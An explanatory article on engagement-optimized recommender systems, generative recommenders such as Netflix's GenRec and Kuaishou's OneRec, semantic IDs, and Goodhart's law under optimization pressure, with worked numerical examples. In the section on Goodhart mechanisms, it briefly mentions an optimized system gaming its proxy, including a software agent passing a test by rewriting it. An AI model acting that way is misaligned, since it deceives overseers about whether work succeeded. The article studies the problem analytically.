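# Generative and LLM-based recommenders, and the optimization of generated content for engagement

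## Engagement as a proxy in recommender systems

A recommender system is software that decides which content a user sees and in what order. Such systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube or TikTok, and arrange the front pages of online shops. For most of their history, they have chosen from a finite catalogue of existing items made by other people. Models that generate text, images or conversation can now produce a new item for one user and change it as that user reacts.

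A recommender's effect on its users, whether it ranks content or generates it, depends heavily on what its owners optimize it for. Owners of feeds have mostly optimized for engagement, meaning measured use of the product, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and session length. Engagement often coincides with what people want, but the cases where it doesn't are already well documented in systems that only rank.

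### How a feed ranks

A feed has to leave out nearly all the posts it could show. Twitter users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). Instagram is a useful example of how a feed filters posts because its owner, Meta, has published a fair amount about the process.

Meta (2023) described the ranking of Explore, where Instagram users look for new things, as a funnel. Retrieval first draws candidates from billions of items. One retrieval method uses a pair of neural networks. One network turns data about the user into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a post, and training moves the two lists closer together when the user liked or otherwise engaged with the post. Posts whose numbers lie near the user's become candidates. A light model then narrows thousands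 of candidates to about a hundred. For each of these, a heavier model estimates the probabilities of different user actions, such as clicking, liking, or asking to see less. A last pass demotes harmful posts and breaks up runs of posts by the same author. Meta can fine-tune its ranking models every hour, which means continuing their training on fresh data.

Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists some of the predictions used for recommendations in the main feed. They include how likely a user is to scroll to the next post, open the author's profile, click to comment or turn on the sound, and how long the user will stay in short videos after opening one. The inputs are mostly past behaviour. For example, to predict whether someone will turn on the sound, the system uses how often that person and others have done so before. Two entries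 differ from the rest: the chance that the user would click "Interested" if Instagram asked, and a language model's score for how informative a post is. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

To sort the posts, the system needs a single number for each. In Explore, Meta multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with a minus sign for unwelcome actions:

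score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) − c × P(see less) + …, where a, b and c are the weights

Suppose three posts remain at this stage, with made-up probabilities, and the weights are 1 for a click, 2 for a like, 5 for a comment and 10 for "see less".

| Post | Click | Like | Comment | See less | Score | Score if a comment counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
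| How to fix a tap | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The quarrel post ranks first with a score of 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.58, and most of its lead comes from comments. Lowering the comment weight to 1 moves it to last place, even though the posts and predictions are unchanged.

The weights therefore matter a great deal, and companies set them largely by experiment. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a product and compares what the two groups do. Meta describes a similar automated method in which engineers choose a goal metric and set a limit on how far other metrics may fall. A search procedure then tests different settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month.

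### Why companies use it

Ideally, a recommender system would rank posts by their value to the reader, but logs don't record that value. Companies therefore optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the system's designers or users value.

Engagement is a convenient proxy because it is easy to measure, as Ziv Epstein, who led an audit of X's feed, told Stanford (2026). Every scroll produces data without anyone having to answer a question, and the data arrive fast enough for hourly retraining. Engagement also tracks revenue, since ad-funded platforms sell attention. Companies also measure retention, the share of users who return after a stated interval. Retention better reflects the long-term health of the business, but it takes longer to measure and is hard to trace to any one post.

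The main alternative to inferring engagement from users' behaviour is to ask them for approval signals, which are explicit verdicts on an output, such as a thumbs-up or a tap on "Not interested". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 participants, some of them from seven large platforms, who saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement and named the quantity and quality of the data among the main obstacles. Approval signals also have faults. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds as a whole, for instance by the balance of views, which a verdict on a single post cannot express. Verdicts given on the spot can also reward flattery, a problem that chatbot researchers call sycophancy.

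A specification failure occurs when a system does well on its stated objective but harm follows because the objective omits or misstates what matters. The quarrel at the top of the table would be a small example if the reader would rather not have seen it, since the software made no error in its calculations. The wider pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

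### Impulses that users do not endorse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a platform would go wrong even if its sole aim were its users' welfare, because it infers what people want from what they do. Advertising is therefore not the only cause of the problem. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host's inference would have been correct if the bowl had held salad.

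In the model, a user meets items one at a time. With probability p an item triggers an impulse ("system 1") and the user goes on to the next without thinking about it. Otherwise the reflective side of the user ("system 2") decides whether to stay. Items have an average value v to system 2 until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs W, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content and q its span. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the user's expected net benefit, S, are then

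T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those consumed after system 2 was done. If S would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

For example, let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, with no moreishness. The user consumes 5 items and gains 10. The platform could lengthen the session to 10 items by offering either content with a longer span (q = 0.9) or more moreish content (p = 5/6). Session logs would record 10 items in both cases, but the longer span raises the user's gain to 20, while the added moreishness lowers it to 5.

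As moreishness increases further, the session grows to 15 items at p = 10/11, where the user's gain is exactly zero. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks where the benefit to the user reaches zero. A company that kept increasing moreishness would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse as people went "cold turkey". Retention therefore falls too late to be an early warning in this model, because people keep coming back as long as a visit is worth slightly more than nothing.

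In the model, engagement is a good proxy if no content is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. When it fails, the content that maximizes engagement is either more moreish than the content that would serve the user best, or it holds the user's interest for longer at a lower value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Moreishness can also increase along with quality, so that benefit and engagement rise together at first and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out which of these situations they are in, for example by comparing the time people spend with the time they say they wanted to spend.

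Among other simplifications, the model assumes that items do not adapt to the user during a session and that users correctly forecast what a visit will be worth to them. Its more contestable assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to choose content recommended on the basis of what they actually wanted, and enjoyed it more. Recommendations based on what they ideally wanted left them feeling that their time had been better spent, and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Someone who puts enjoyment first could read this result as support for catering to immediate wants. But users' lower willingness to return after those recommendations should worry a company whatever its view of welfare.

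### What an audit of Twitter found

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a gap in a working feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that the person followed. The chronological set served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They could take part up to four times, which gave 1,730 usable responses.

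The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, the typical spread between users in the chronological condition). They were also more partisan and more often attacked the political side opposed to the author's, by 0.24 SD each. Readers came away with a worse view of their own political opponents (−0.17 SD) and a slightly better view of their own side (0.08 SD). Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06 SD) but preferred the chronological ones when the tweets were political (−0.18 SD). When users rated whether they wanted the political tweets, from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the average was 0.52 for the chronological set and 0.47 for the ranked one.

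These differences are modest, and they do not show that users disliked the ranked feed. People mostly wanted what either feed gave them. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, yet it barely increased how much users said they wanted what they saw, and it reduced this for political content.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that good moods bring people back, but readers reported more of all four emotions. When the researchers re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This result provides little evidence of how a full feed built on stated preferences would look, because there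 were so few tweets to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users at large, and the audit measured reactions to single tweets without checking whether they lasted.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the experiment had nearly 5,000 participants, and moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

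A second audit suggests that the weight X's ranking formula gives to replies may be part of the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American users in late 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values. This was much less true of the posts they replied to, presumably because people reply to things they object to. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, yet X's published weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as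 much as a predicted like.

This is the comment weight in the table. The explanation remains a conjecture, since Epstein and colleagues did not test it causally and had only 961 engagement events, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agrees with much of it. In a response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He also said X had since boosted that predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

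### Training on a score

A ranking system scores existing posts. To use a similar score on a system that generates content, engineers have to build the score into its training.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, estimating at each step which token is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful replies then makes it more like an assistant. To go beyond imitating examples, engineers often train a separate reward model to predict a score for an output, such as the chance that a user would approve of it or continue the conversation. The reward model's role is roughly that of Meta's weighted sum in a feed.

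In reinforcement learning, the language model produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the language model can learn ways of writing that nobody demonstrated to it. If the score represents clicks or session length, these will be ways that draw clicks or lengthen sessions.

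## Four kinds of system called generative recommenders

Researchers and companies use "generative recommender" for systems that pose different risks. Some use a language model to choose items from the same catalogue as an ordinary feed. Others generate the text or video that the user sees. Most generative recommenders fall into one of four groups.

| System | What the model produces | What the user sees |
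|---|---|---|
| Language-model ranker | A score for each existing item | Existing items in a new order |
| Generative retrieval | Codes that identify an existing item | Existing items in a new order |
| AI editor | A changed or repackaged version of an existing item | For example, someone's article under a new headline |
| AI creator | A new item, or a reply in a conversation | Content that did not exist before |

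*Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the names "AI editor" and "AI creator" for two parts of a proposed system called GeneRec. A system's name doesn't reliably show which group it belongs in. Netflix's GenRec is a ranker, while *GenRec* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different framework.

### Netflix's ranker

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Netflix replaced a ranker built on thousands of hand-designed input signals with a language model whose input is a written account of the member. The account covers what the person played and for how long, what they gave a thumbs-up, and details such as the device and time of day. Netflix leaves out very short plays and summarizes binge-watching sessions. This kind of trimming cut the text from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700 with almost no loss of accuracy.

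An ordinary language model would recommend titles by writing them out. According to Li and colleagues, off-the-shelf models that do this favour globally popular titles and invent some that Netflix does not carry. GenRec, despite its name, generates no text when it recommends. The model processes the member's account once and condenses it into a list of numbers. A final layer scores each title by combining this list with one learned for that title. The layer only has entries for titles in the catalogue, so GenRec cannot recommend anything else.

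Netflix trains GenRec to give high scores to titles that members later played at length or rated highly. Separate reward models set the weight of each training example, with more weight for viewing that has tended to go with return visits, sustained use and exploration of the catalogue. Li and colleagues say that without these weights the model might favour binge-watching over discovery, or immediate clicks over retention. Netflix calls the goal long-term member satisfaction, but the reward models estimate it largely from continued use, which is weak evidence of satisfaction if Kleinberg and colleagues are right.

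Netflix ran GenRec on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. The company's core metric rose by 0.006%, which is statistically significant at Netflix's size but very small. More strikingly, GenRec matched a mature system while using about one-fortieth as many labelled examples in its final stage of training.

### How a semantic ID identifies an item

Generative retrieval means recommending an item by generating its identifier, token by token. Giving every item its own token is impractical when that requires a vocabulary of a billion tokens. Random numbers would avoid this problem but carry no information about which items are alike. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced semantic IDs, short sequences of learned codes that reflect an item's content. On Amazon data for sports and outdoor products, the paper's model placed the correct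 next product among its top five guesses 2.6% of the time with semantic IDs and 0.7% with random ones.

To make a semantic ID, Rajput and colleagues first turn the item's description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A text encoder converts a product's title, price, brand and category into 768 numbers, and a second network compresses these to 32. Products with similar descriptions get similar lists.

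The next step, called quantization, replaces the list with a few whole numbers. The first level has a codebook of 256 reference lists. The system finds the reference list nearest to the item's list, records its position in the codebook as the first code, and subtracts it from the item's list. It repeats this with the remainder at a second level, which has its own 256 reference lists, and then with what is left at a third.

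Suppose an item's list had only two numbers, (6.3, 2.8).

| Level | List to match | Nearest reference list | Code | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.3, 2.8) | (6.0, 3.0) | 7 | (0.3, −0.2) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.0) | 1 | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| 3 | (−0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, −0.1) | 4 | (0.0, −0.1) |

The semantic ID is (7, 1, 4). The first code gives the item's rough position, and the later ones refine it. When Rajput and colleagues examined beauty products using only four first-level codes, most of the hair products shared one code. The ID leaves out the final remainder, and *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that this rounding substantially changes which items count as close neighbours.

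Three levels of 256 codes give 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Rajput and colleagues' datasets had between 10,000 and 20,000 products each, so at most about one sequence in 840 could belong to a product. Two similar products can still get the same three codes, so a fourth code tells them apart. This raises the number of possible sequences to about 4.3 billion (the paper's figure of 4 trillion is a mistake).

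To recommend, the system writes the user's history as one long string of codes, and a model trained on many such histories predicts the codes that come next. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its codes:

P(item) = P(first code) × P(second code, given the first) × P(third code, given the first two)

### Keeping the output inside the catalogue

This procedure can generate a sequence that doesn't belong to any real item. In Rajput and colleagues' experiments, between 0.1% and 1.6% of the top ten predictions were invalid, which is a low rate given how few of the possible sequences were valid. The system can discard an invalid prediction and take the next best one.

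Discarding works less well when a company wants to recommend only some of its items, such as products in stock or videos from the past week. The model could then use all its computing time generating real items that it isn't allowed to show. The usual solution is constrained decoding, which blocks invalid codes while the model is generating. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) explains it with three items, whose IDs are (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 3). The software stores these as a tree of permitted beginnings. No ID starts with 2, so it sets the probability of code 2 to zero at the first step. If the model picks 1, only 2 and then 1 can follow. If it picks 3, the next code must be 1, and the last can be 2 or 3.

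Su and colleagues built a version fast enough for YouTube, where they used it to restrict a model to 20 million fresh videos. The check added 0.033 milliseconds to each step.

Even with every invalid code blocked, the system can miss the most probable item. Checking every valid sequence takes too long, so most systems use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings at each step. For example, in the three-item catalogue, the model might give a first code of 1 a probability of 0.45 and a first code of 3 a probability of 0.55, split evenly between the two items that begin with 3. The item (1, 2, 1) is the most probable at 0.45, and the other two have 0.275 each. A search that keeps only one beginning would choose 3 and miss (1, 2, 1). Real systems keep far more beginnings, which makes such misses less likely.

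### OneRec

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used semantic IDs to build a system that replaces the whole ranking funnel with one model. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its semantic IDs have three levels of 8,192 codes each, which allow about 550 billion sequences. The model generates a session of five videos at a time instead of only the next one.

The model first learns to reproduce successful sessions, judged by criteria such as whether the user watched at least five of the videos, whether total watch time passed a threshold, and whether the user liked, saved or shared anything. Engagement therefore determines the training examples even before a reward is introduced.

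The next stage, preference alignment, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique from chatbot training. DPO needs pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Chatbot developers can get these by showing a person two answers to the same question, but a feed shows each user only one list per request, so the user's reaction to a different list is unknown. Deng and colleagues estimate that reaction with a reward model trained on Kuaishou's logs to predict a session's watch time and the chances of views, follows and likes.

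For a random 1% of training samples, OneRec generates 128 candidate sessions for the user. The reward model scores them all, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[new(best)/old(best)] − β log[new(worst)/old(worst)] )

Here new(best) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the best session, and old(best) is the probability that session had before this round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. With β = 1 and a model that hasn't changed yet, the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the best session and halves that of the worst, the loss falls to 0.22. Kuaishou repeats the process with the updated model, so each round's pairs come from sessions generated by the previous round's model.

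In an A/B test on 1% of Kuaishou's main-page traffic, OneRec raised total watch time by 1.68% and average view duration by 6.56% over the existing system. The same model without preference alignment raised them by 1.21% and 5.01%. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that OneRec did less well on interactions such as likes. These results don't show whether the extra watch time came from longer-lasting interest or from an urge to keep watching.

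The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version that handled about 25% of requests in Kuaishou's two apps and raised time spent by 0.54% in one and 1.24% in the other. Kuaishou's engineers note that a model which only imitates logs inherits the choices of the older recommender that produced those logs, so they used reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. The reward comes from a network that learns how to combine signals such as clicks, likes and watch time for each user, instead of from hand-set weights.

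As a side effect, reinforcement learning made the model produce many more invalid IDs. According to the report, penalizing poor outputs shifts probability towards the output that is currently most probable, until some valid codes become as improbable as invalid ones. Kuaishou added a further reward for producing valid IDs.

### A new optimizer for the same catalogue

GenRec and OneRec work very differently, but both can only show items that already exist. Their catalogues are closed in the sense that the recommender cannot add items to them, although people may upload new ones every minute.

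*From Token Generation to Item Ranking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model's code probabilities contain enough information to rank the items, and the system decodes them exactly, scoring each item directly could produce the same ranking. Generating the codes one at a time meets the first condition, because multiplying the code probabilities gives the probability of every item. Beam search fails the second, as the three-item example shows. So for ranking, generating codes adds no expressive power over direct scoring. The proof covers only the final ranking and doesn't imply that the two methods are equally easy to train or need the same compute to run.

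Whole-page systems are a little harder to classify. InfoQ's *How Netflix Built GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that generates a member's entire homepage in one pass, which used to take separate components. According to *LEGIT* (2026), GenPage represents each entity on the page as a single token and blocks tokens that would break business rules. The number of possible pages is enormous, but each page is an arrangement of entities that Netflix already has.

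A recommender with a closed catalogue can still do harm, as the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues showed, and a better optimizer may find a user's weaknesses more reliably. OneRec's designers wanted a single model partly so that they could train it directly on the final objective, instead of tuning a chain of stages with conflicting objectives. Others are adopting the approach, and *ReAlign* (2026) lists versions for shopping search and large-scale advertising. But all of these systems can only show items that someone has already made, which limits how engaging their recommendations can be.

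### Editors and creators

Wang and colleagues proposed GeneRec to remove that limit. They argued that existing items may not meet a person's needs, and that clicks are a slow way to express those needs. A module called the instructor takes in the user's requests and past behaviour and decides whether to generate anything. The AI editor changes an existing item, for instance by restyling a short video or cutting it to the part one viewer would like. The AI creator makes a new item using the user's requests and behaviour, together with information from the web. Their example is a music video of a song performed by a singer who never recorded it.

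A generated item can then either join the catalogue and be ranked against items made by people, or go straight to the user without any ranking. Wang and colleagues would allow skipping the ranking when the user has clearly asked for generated content or has rejected human-made items many times.

They also tested an AI editor on thumbnails, the still images that represent videos in a feed, using data from 7,895 users and 4,570 short videos. One method selected the video frame closest to the thumbnails of videos the user had liked. The other used an image generator to draw a new thumbnail, guided by the video and by other videos the user had liked. The score measured how similar the result was to the thumbnails the user had liked before, with a maximum of 1.

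| Thumbnail | Similarity to those the user liked |
|---|---|
| Random frame | 0.480 |
| Uploader's own choice | 0.498 |
| Frame selected for the user | 0.514 |
| Image generated for the user | 0.537 |

Nobody was shown the thumbnails, so the experiment measured their resemblance to past likes, not their appeal. For one user, the generated thumbnail showed the man in the video wearing a white shirt and a red tie because of what that user had liked before. Frame selection could not have done this, because it can only choose among recorded frames. Wang and colleagues concede that the generated image was not entirely faithful to the video.

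They do call for checks on accuracy, bias, privacy, safety and legality. But they consider click-through rate, viewing time and retention still applicable for judging whether users are satisfied, alongside ratings and comments. That would apply the old proxies to a system that can change the content itself. They also suggest deleting generated items once the user has seen them, to prevent misuse. This would make an audit like the one at Twitter much harder, because researchers would have no copy to examine.

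### Hard cases

Many products combine these functions. A useful test is which parts of the screen could change if the company trained the system on a different score.

Suppose a feed places a generated summary above a post that a person wrote. A different score could change which post appears but not how it is worded. It could change the summary's wording, so the summarizer is an AI editor. The post limits what the summary can contain only if training or a later check enforces a match between them. A summarizer trained for accuracy would add little engagement pressure to the feed, but one trained on whether readers open the post could learn to write teasers that leave out the main point.

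A feed that ranks AI videos made by other users, like Meta's Vibes or OpenAI's Sora app, still works with a closed catalogue, because each video existed before the ranker scored it for this viewer. If the company also trains the video generator on the feed's results, the ranker and the generator become one system that can make whatever the feed rewards. Users can create a slower version of this loop by copying the prompts behind last week's most popular videos.

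The classification of a system that assembles an advertisement for one viewer depends on where the parts come from. An advertiser who supplies five headlines, four pictures and three buttons has approved 60 possible advertisements, few enough for a reviewer to look at them all. Twenty options in each of five slots would give 3.2 million combinations, which is too many to review. Someone can still check the 100 parts, although a true headline may mislead when it appears beside the wrong picture. When a model writes the headline, as in advertising systems that companies have trained on clicks, there is no complete list of parts to check. The model is an editor if it rewords the advertiser's text and a creator if it writes an advertisement from scratch.

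The last case is a chatbot that suggests products. Wang and colleagues distinguish conversational recommenders from GeneRec because conversational recommenders retrieve items made by people. This is true of the products, since a shop can restrict its chatbot to valid product IDs just as YouTube restricts its model to fresh videos. But the chatbot generates the rest of what it says, including the reasons for buying, the compliments and the questions that keep the customer talking, so for that part it is an AI creator. The same could happen at Netflix, because Li and colleagues preserved GenRec's ability to write partly so that it might one day explain its recommendations. The model would still recommend only films from the catalogue, but it could write each member a different reason to watch them.

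## Why searching all possible content differs from searching a catalogue

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that video generators remove the limit that a closed catalogue sets on engagement. In the current system, creators learn what people like and software matches videos to viewers. Karpathy calls this "a very, very poor optimizer" in a post quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. A company with a video generator could instead adjust the generator itself to increase engagement or ad clicks. Karpathy expects this to be much more powerful, and thinks even rewriting the prompts might be enough.

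The argument needs four premises:

1. For some content, the proxy and the user's good come apart.
2. The worst of this content is rare in, or absent from, a catalogue made by people.
3. A generator can produce it.
4. Users' reactions carry enough information for training to find it.

If all four are true, a generator trained on engagement should end up making content that holds attention better and serves people worse than anything in the catalogue.

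### When an imperfect score does harm

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to believe that what engages users can differ from what is good for them, but the gaps were modest. Every proxy is imperfect, but an imperfect score can be harmless no matter how hard a system searches for high scores.

To see why, suppose that each item's score is its value to the user plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The system looks at n items and shows the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of a high score that is value, on average:

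share = variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Here the user gains, on average, half of the winning item's score. The best of 16 items scores 2.50 on average, so the user gains 1.25. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58, so the user gains 2.29. As the search widens, the winner's error also grows and its score overstates its value by more, but each wider search still leaves the user better off.

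This result depends on large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

Suppose one item in 1,000 also contains a trick that raises its score, such as a title that promises something the video never delivers. The tricks vary so much in strength that if the search finds any, the item with the strongest one wins regardless of its value. In a harsher version, a trick also lowers the item's value by 3. The table gives the average value of the winning item.

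| Items searched | Normal error only | With rare tricks | With rare tricks that also do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

A search of 16 items rarely includes a trick, so all three columns are nearly the same at that size. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. By 10,000 a trick almost always wins, and the user does no better than with an item picked at random, or much worse if tricks do harm. Kwa and colleagues call the middle case "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the score rises without limit while the value falls back to its level with no selection. They prove that this happens when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of value, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail.

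Light tails are no protection if the error depends on the value. Suppose all errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 3 for items worth less than −1 and 1 for everything else, perhaps because bait is more varied than good work. As the search widens, nearly all the top-scoring items are bait, and the average value of the winner approaches −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a more extreme case, with heavy tails, in which the value falls without limit even though the error averages zero for items of every value.

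This is why a high correlation between engagement and satisfaction across ordinary content is weak evidence that the highest-scoring content satisfies users. For one kind of heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that safely selecting the top 1% of options requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 simple recommenders serving a user whose stated tastes drifted towards whatever they had already consumed. The test used to choose among the recommenders underestimated this drift, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The recommender with the best test score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available recommender achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive, since such a simple simulation provides little evidence about real users.

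The column of the table that best describes engagement depends partly on how engagement is measured. A click either happens or doesn't, so a predicted click rate cannot exceed 1 and has no heavy tail. Watch time and message counts can run much higher. But large errors can do harm even without a heavy tail. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, users lose more as moreishness inflates engagement further.

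### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest scores partly means selecting for luck. For example, if a team drafts basketball players by height alone, it will tend to get better players, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. The column with only normal error is a pure case of regressional Goodhart, and the result is disappointing but not harmful.

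In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Similarly, viewing time may indicate interest at twenty minutes but an inability to stop at six hours.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), changing one may then not change the other. For example, people comment on posts that matter to them, but provoking them into commenting doesn't make a post matter more.

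Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy, for instance when a creator begs for comments so that the algorithm will promote a post. The system being optimized can also game the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to do this, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a software agent may pass a test by rewriting it.

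All four mechanisms also operate in ordinary feeds. A generator makes the most difference to the extremal one, because it can produce content outside the range of what people have made so far.

### Creators are already searching

One can easily doubt the premise that a human catalogue lacks the worst content, because millions of creators have spent years searching for what holds attention. They watch their statistics, copy whatever did well last week and try again, and those who succeed get more viewers and more money. The catalogue is also so large that adding more items of the same kind would barely raise the best score. In the example with only normal error, the best of a billion items would score about 8.6 and the best of ten billion about 9.1.

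Karpathy concedes part of this, writing that TikTok is "pretty decent" at holding attention but nowhere near what is possible in principle. One reason to agree is that each creator can try only a few variations, because testing a different ending means filming it and waiting for an audience. Many creators also care about their reputation, or about making something good, and won't use a trick they know would work.

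Another reason is that creators make content for audiences, while a generator can make it for one person. Suppose what holds someone's attention depends on ten traits, each with ten levels. That gives ten billion combinations, and a catalogue of a billion items could match at most a tenth of them exactly. A generator could make a missing item when the person who would respond to it opens the app.

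None of this shows how much more engaging content could be than what creators already make. If human attention has a ceiling and the best videos are already near it, a better optimizer can improve on them only slightly, however large the space it searches.

### How far training moves a generator

Generators learn by imitating existing content, so one might expect them to produce more of the same. Developers also deliberately keep them close to it. In reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, and they measure the distance by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

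KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all outputs x of π(x) × log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

Here π₀(x) is the probability of output x under the original model, and π(x) is its probability under the new one. The logarithms are natural, so the KL divergence is in nats, and it is zero if training changes nothing.

Searching a catalogue and training a generator are then different mathematical problems:

catalogue: find the item x with the highest score(x)

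generator: find the model π with the highest [average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1 (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). An extra point of score makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

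A simpler way of applying optimization pressure is best-of-n sampling, where the model generates n outputs and the system shows the one with the highest score. Chai, a companion-app company, has chosen chatbot replies this way. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the original model is approximately

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking all the outputs the model could produce by score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to land at any position u, and the best of n outputs is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to land there. The average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over these best outputs is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 1.84 for the best of 16, and 5.91 for the best of 1,000.

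Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the model rarely generates the same output twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of distance.

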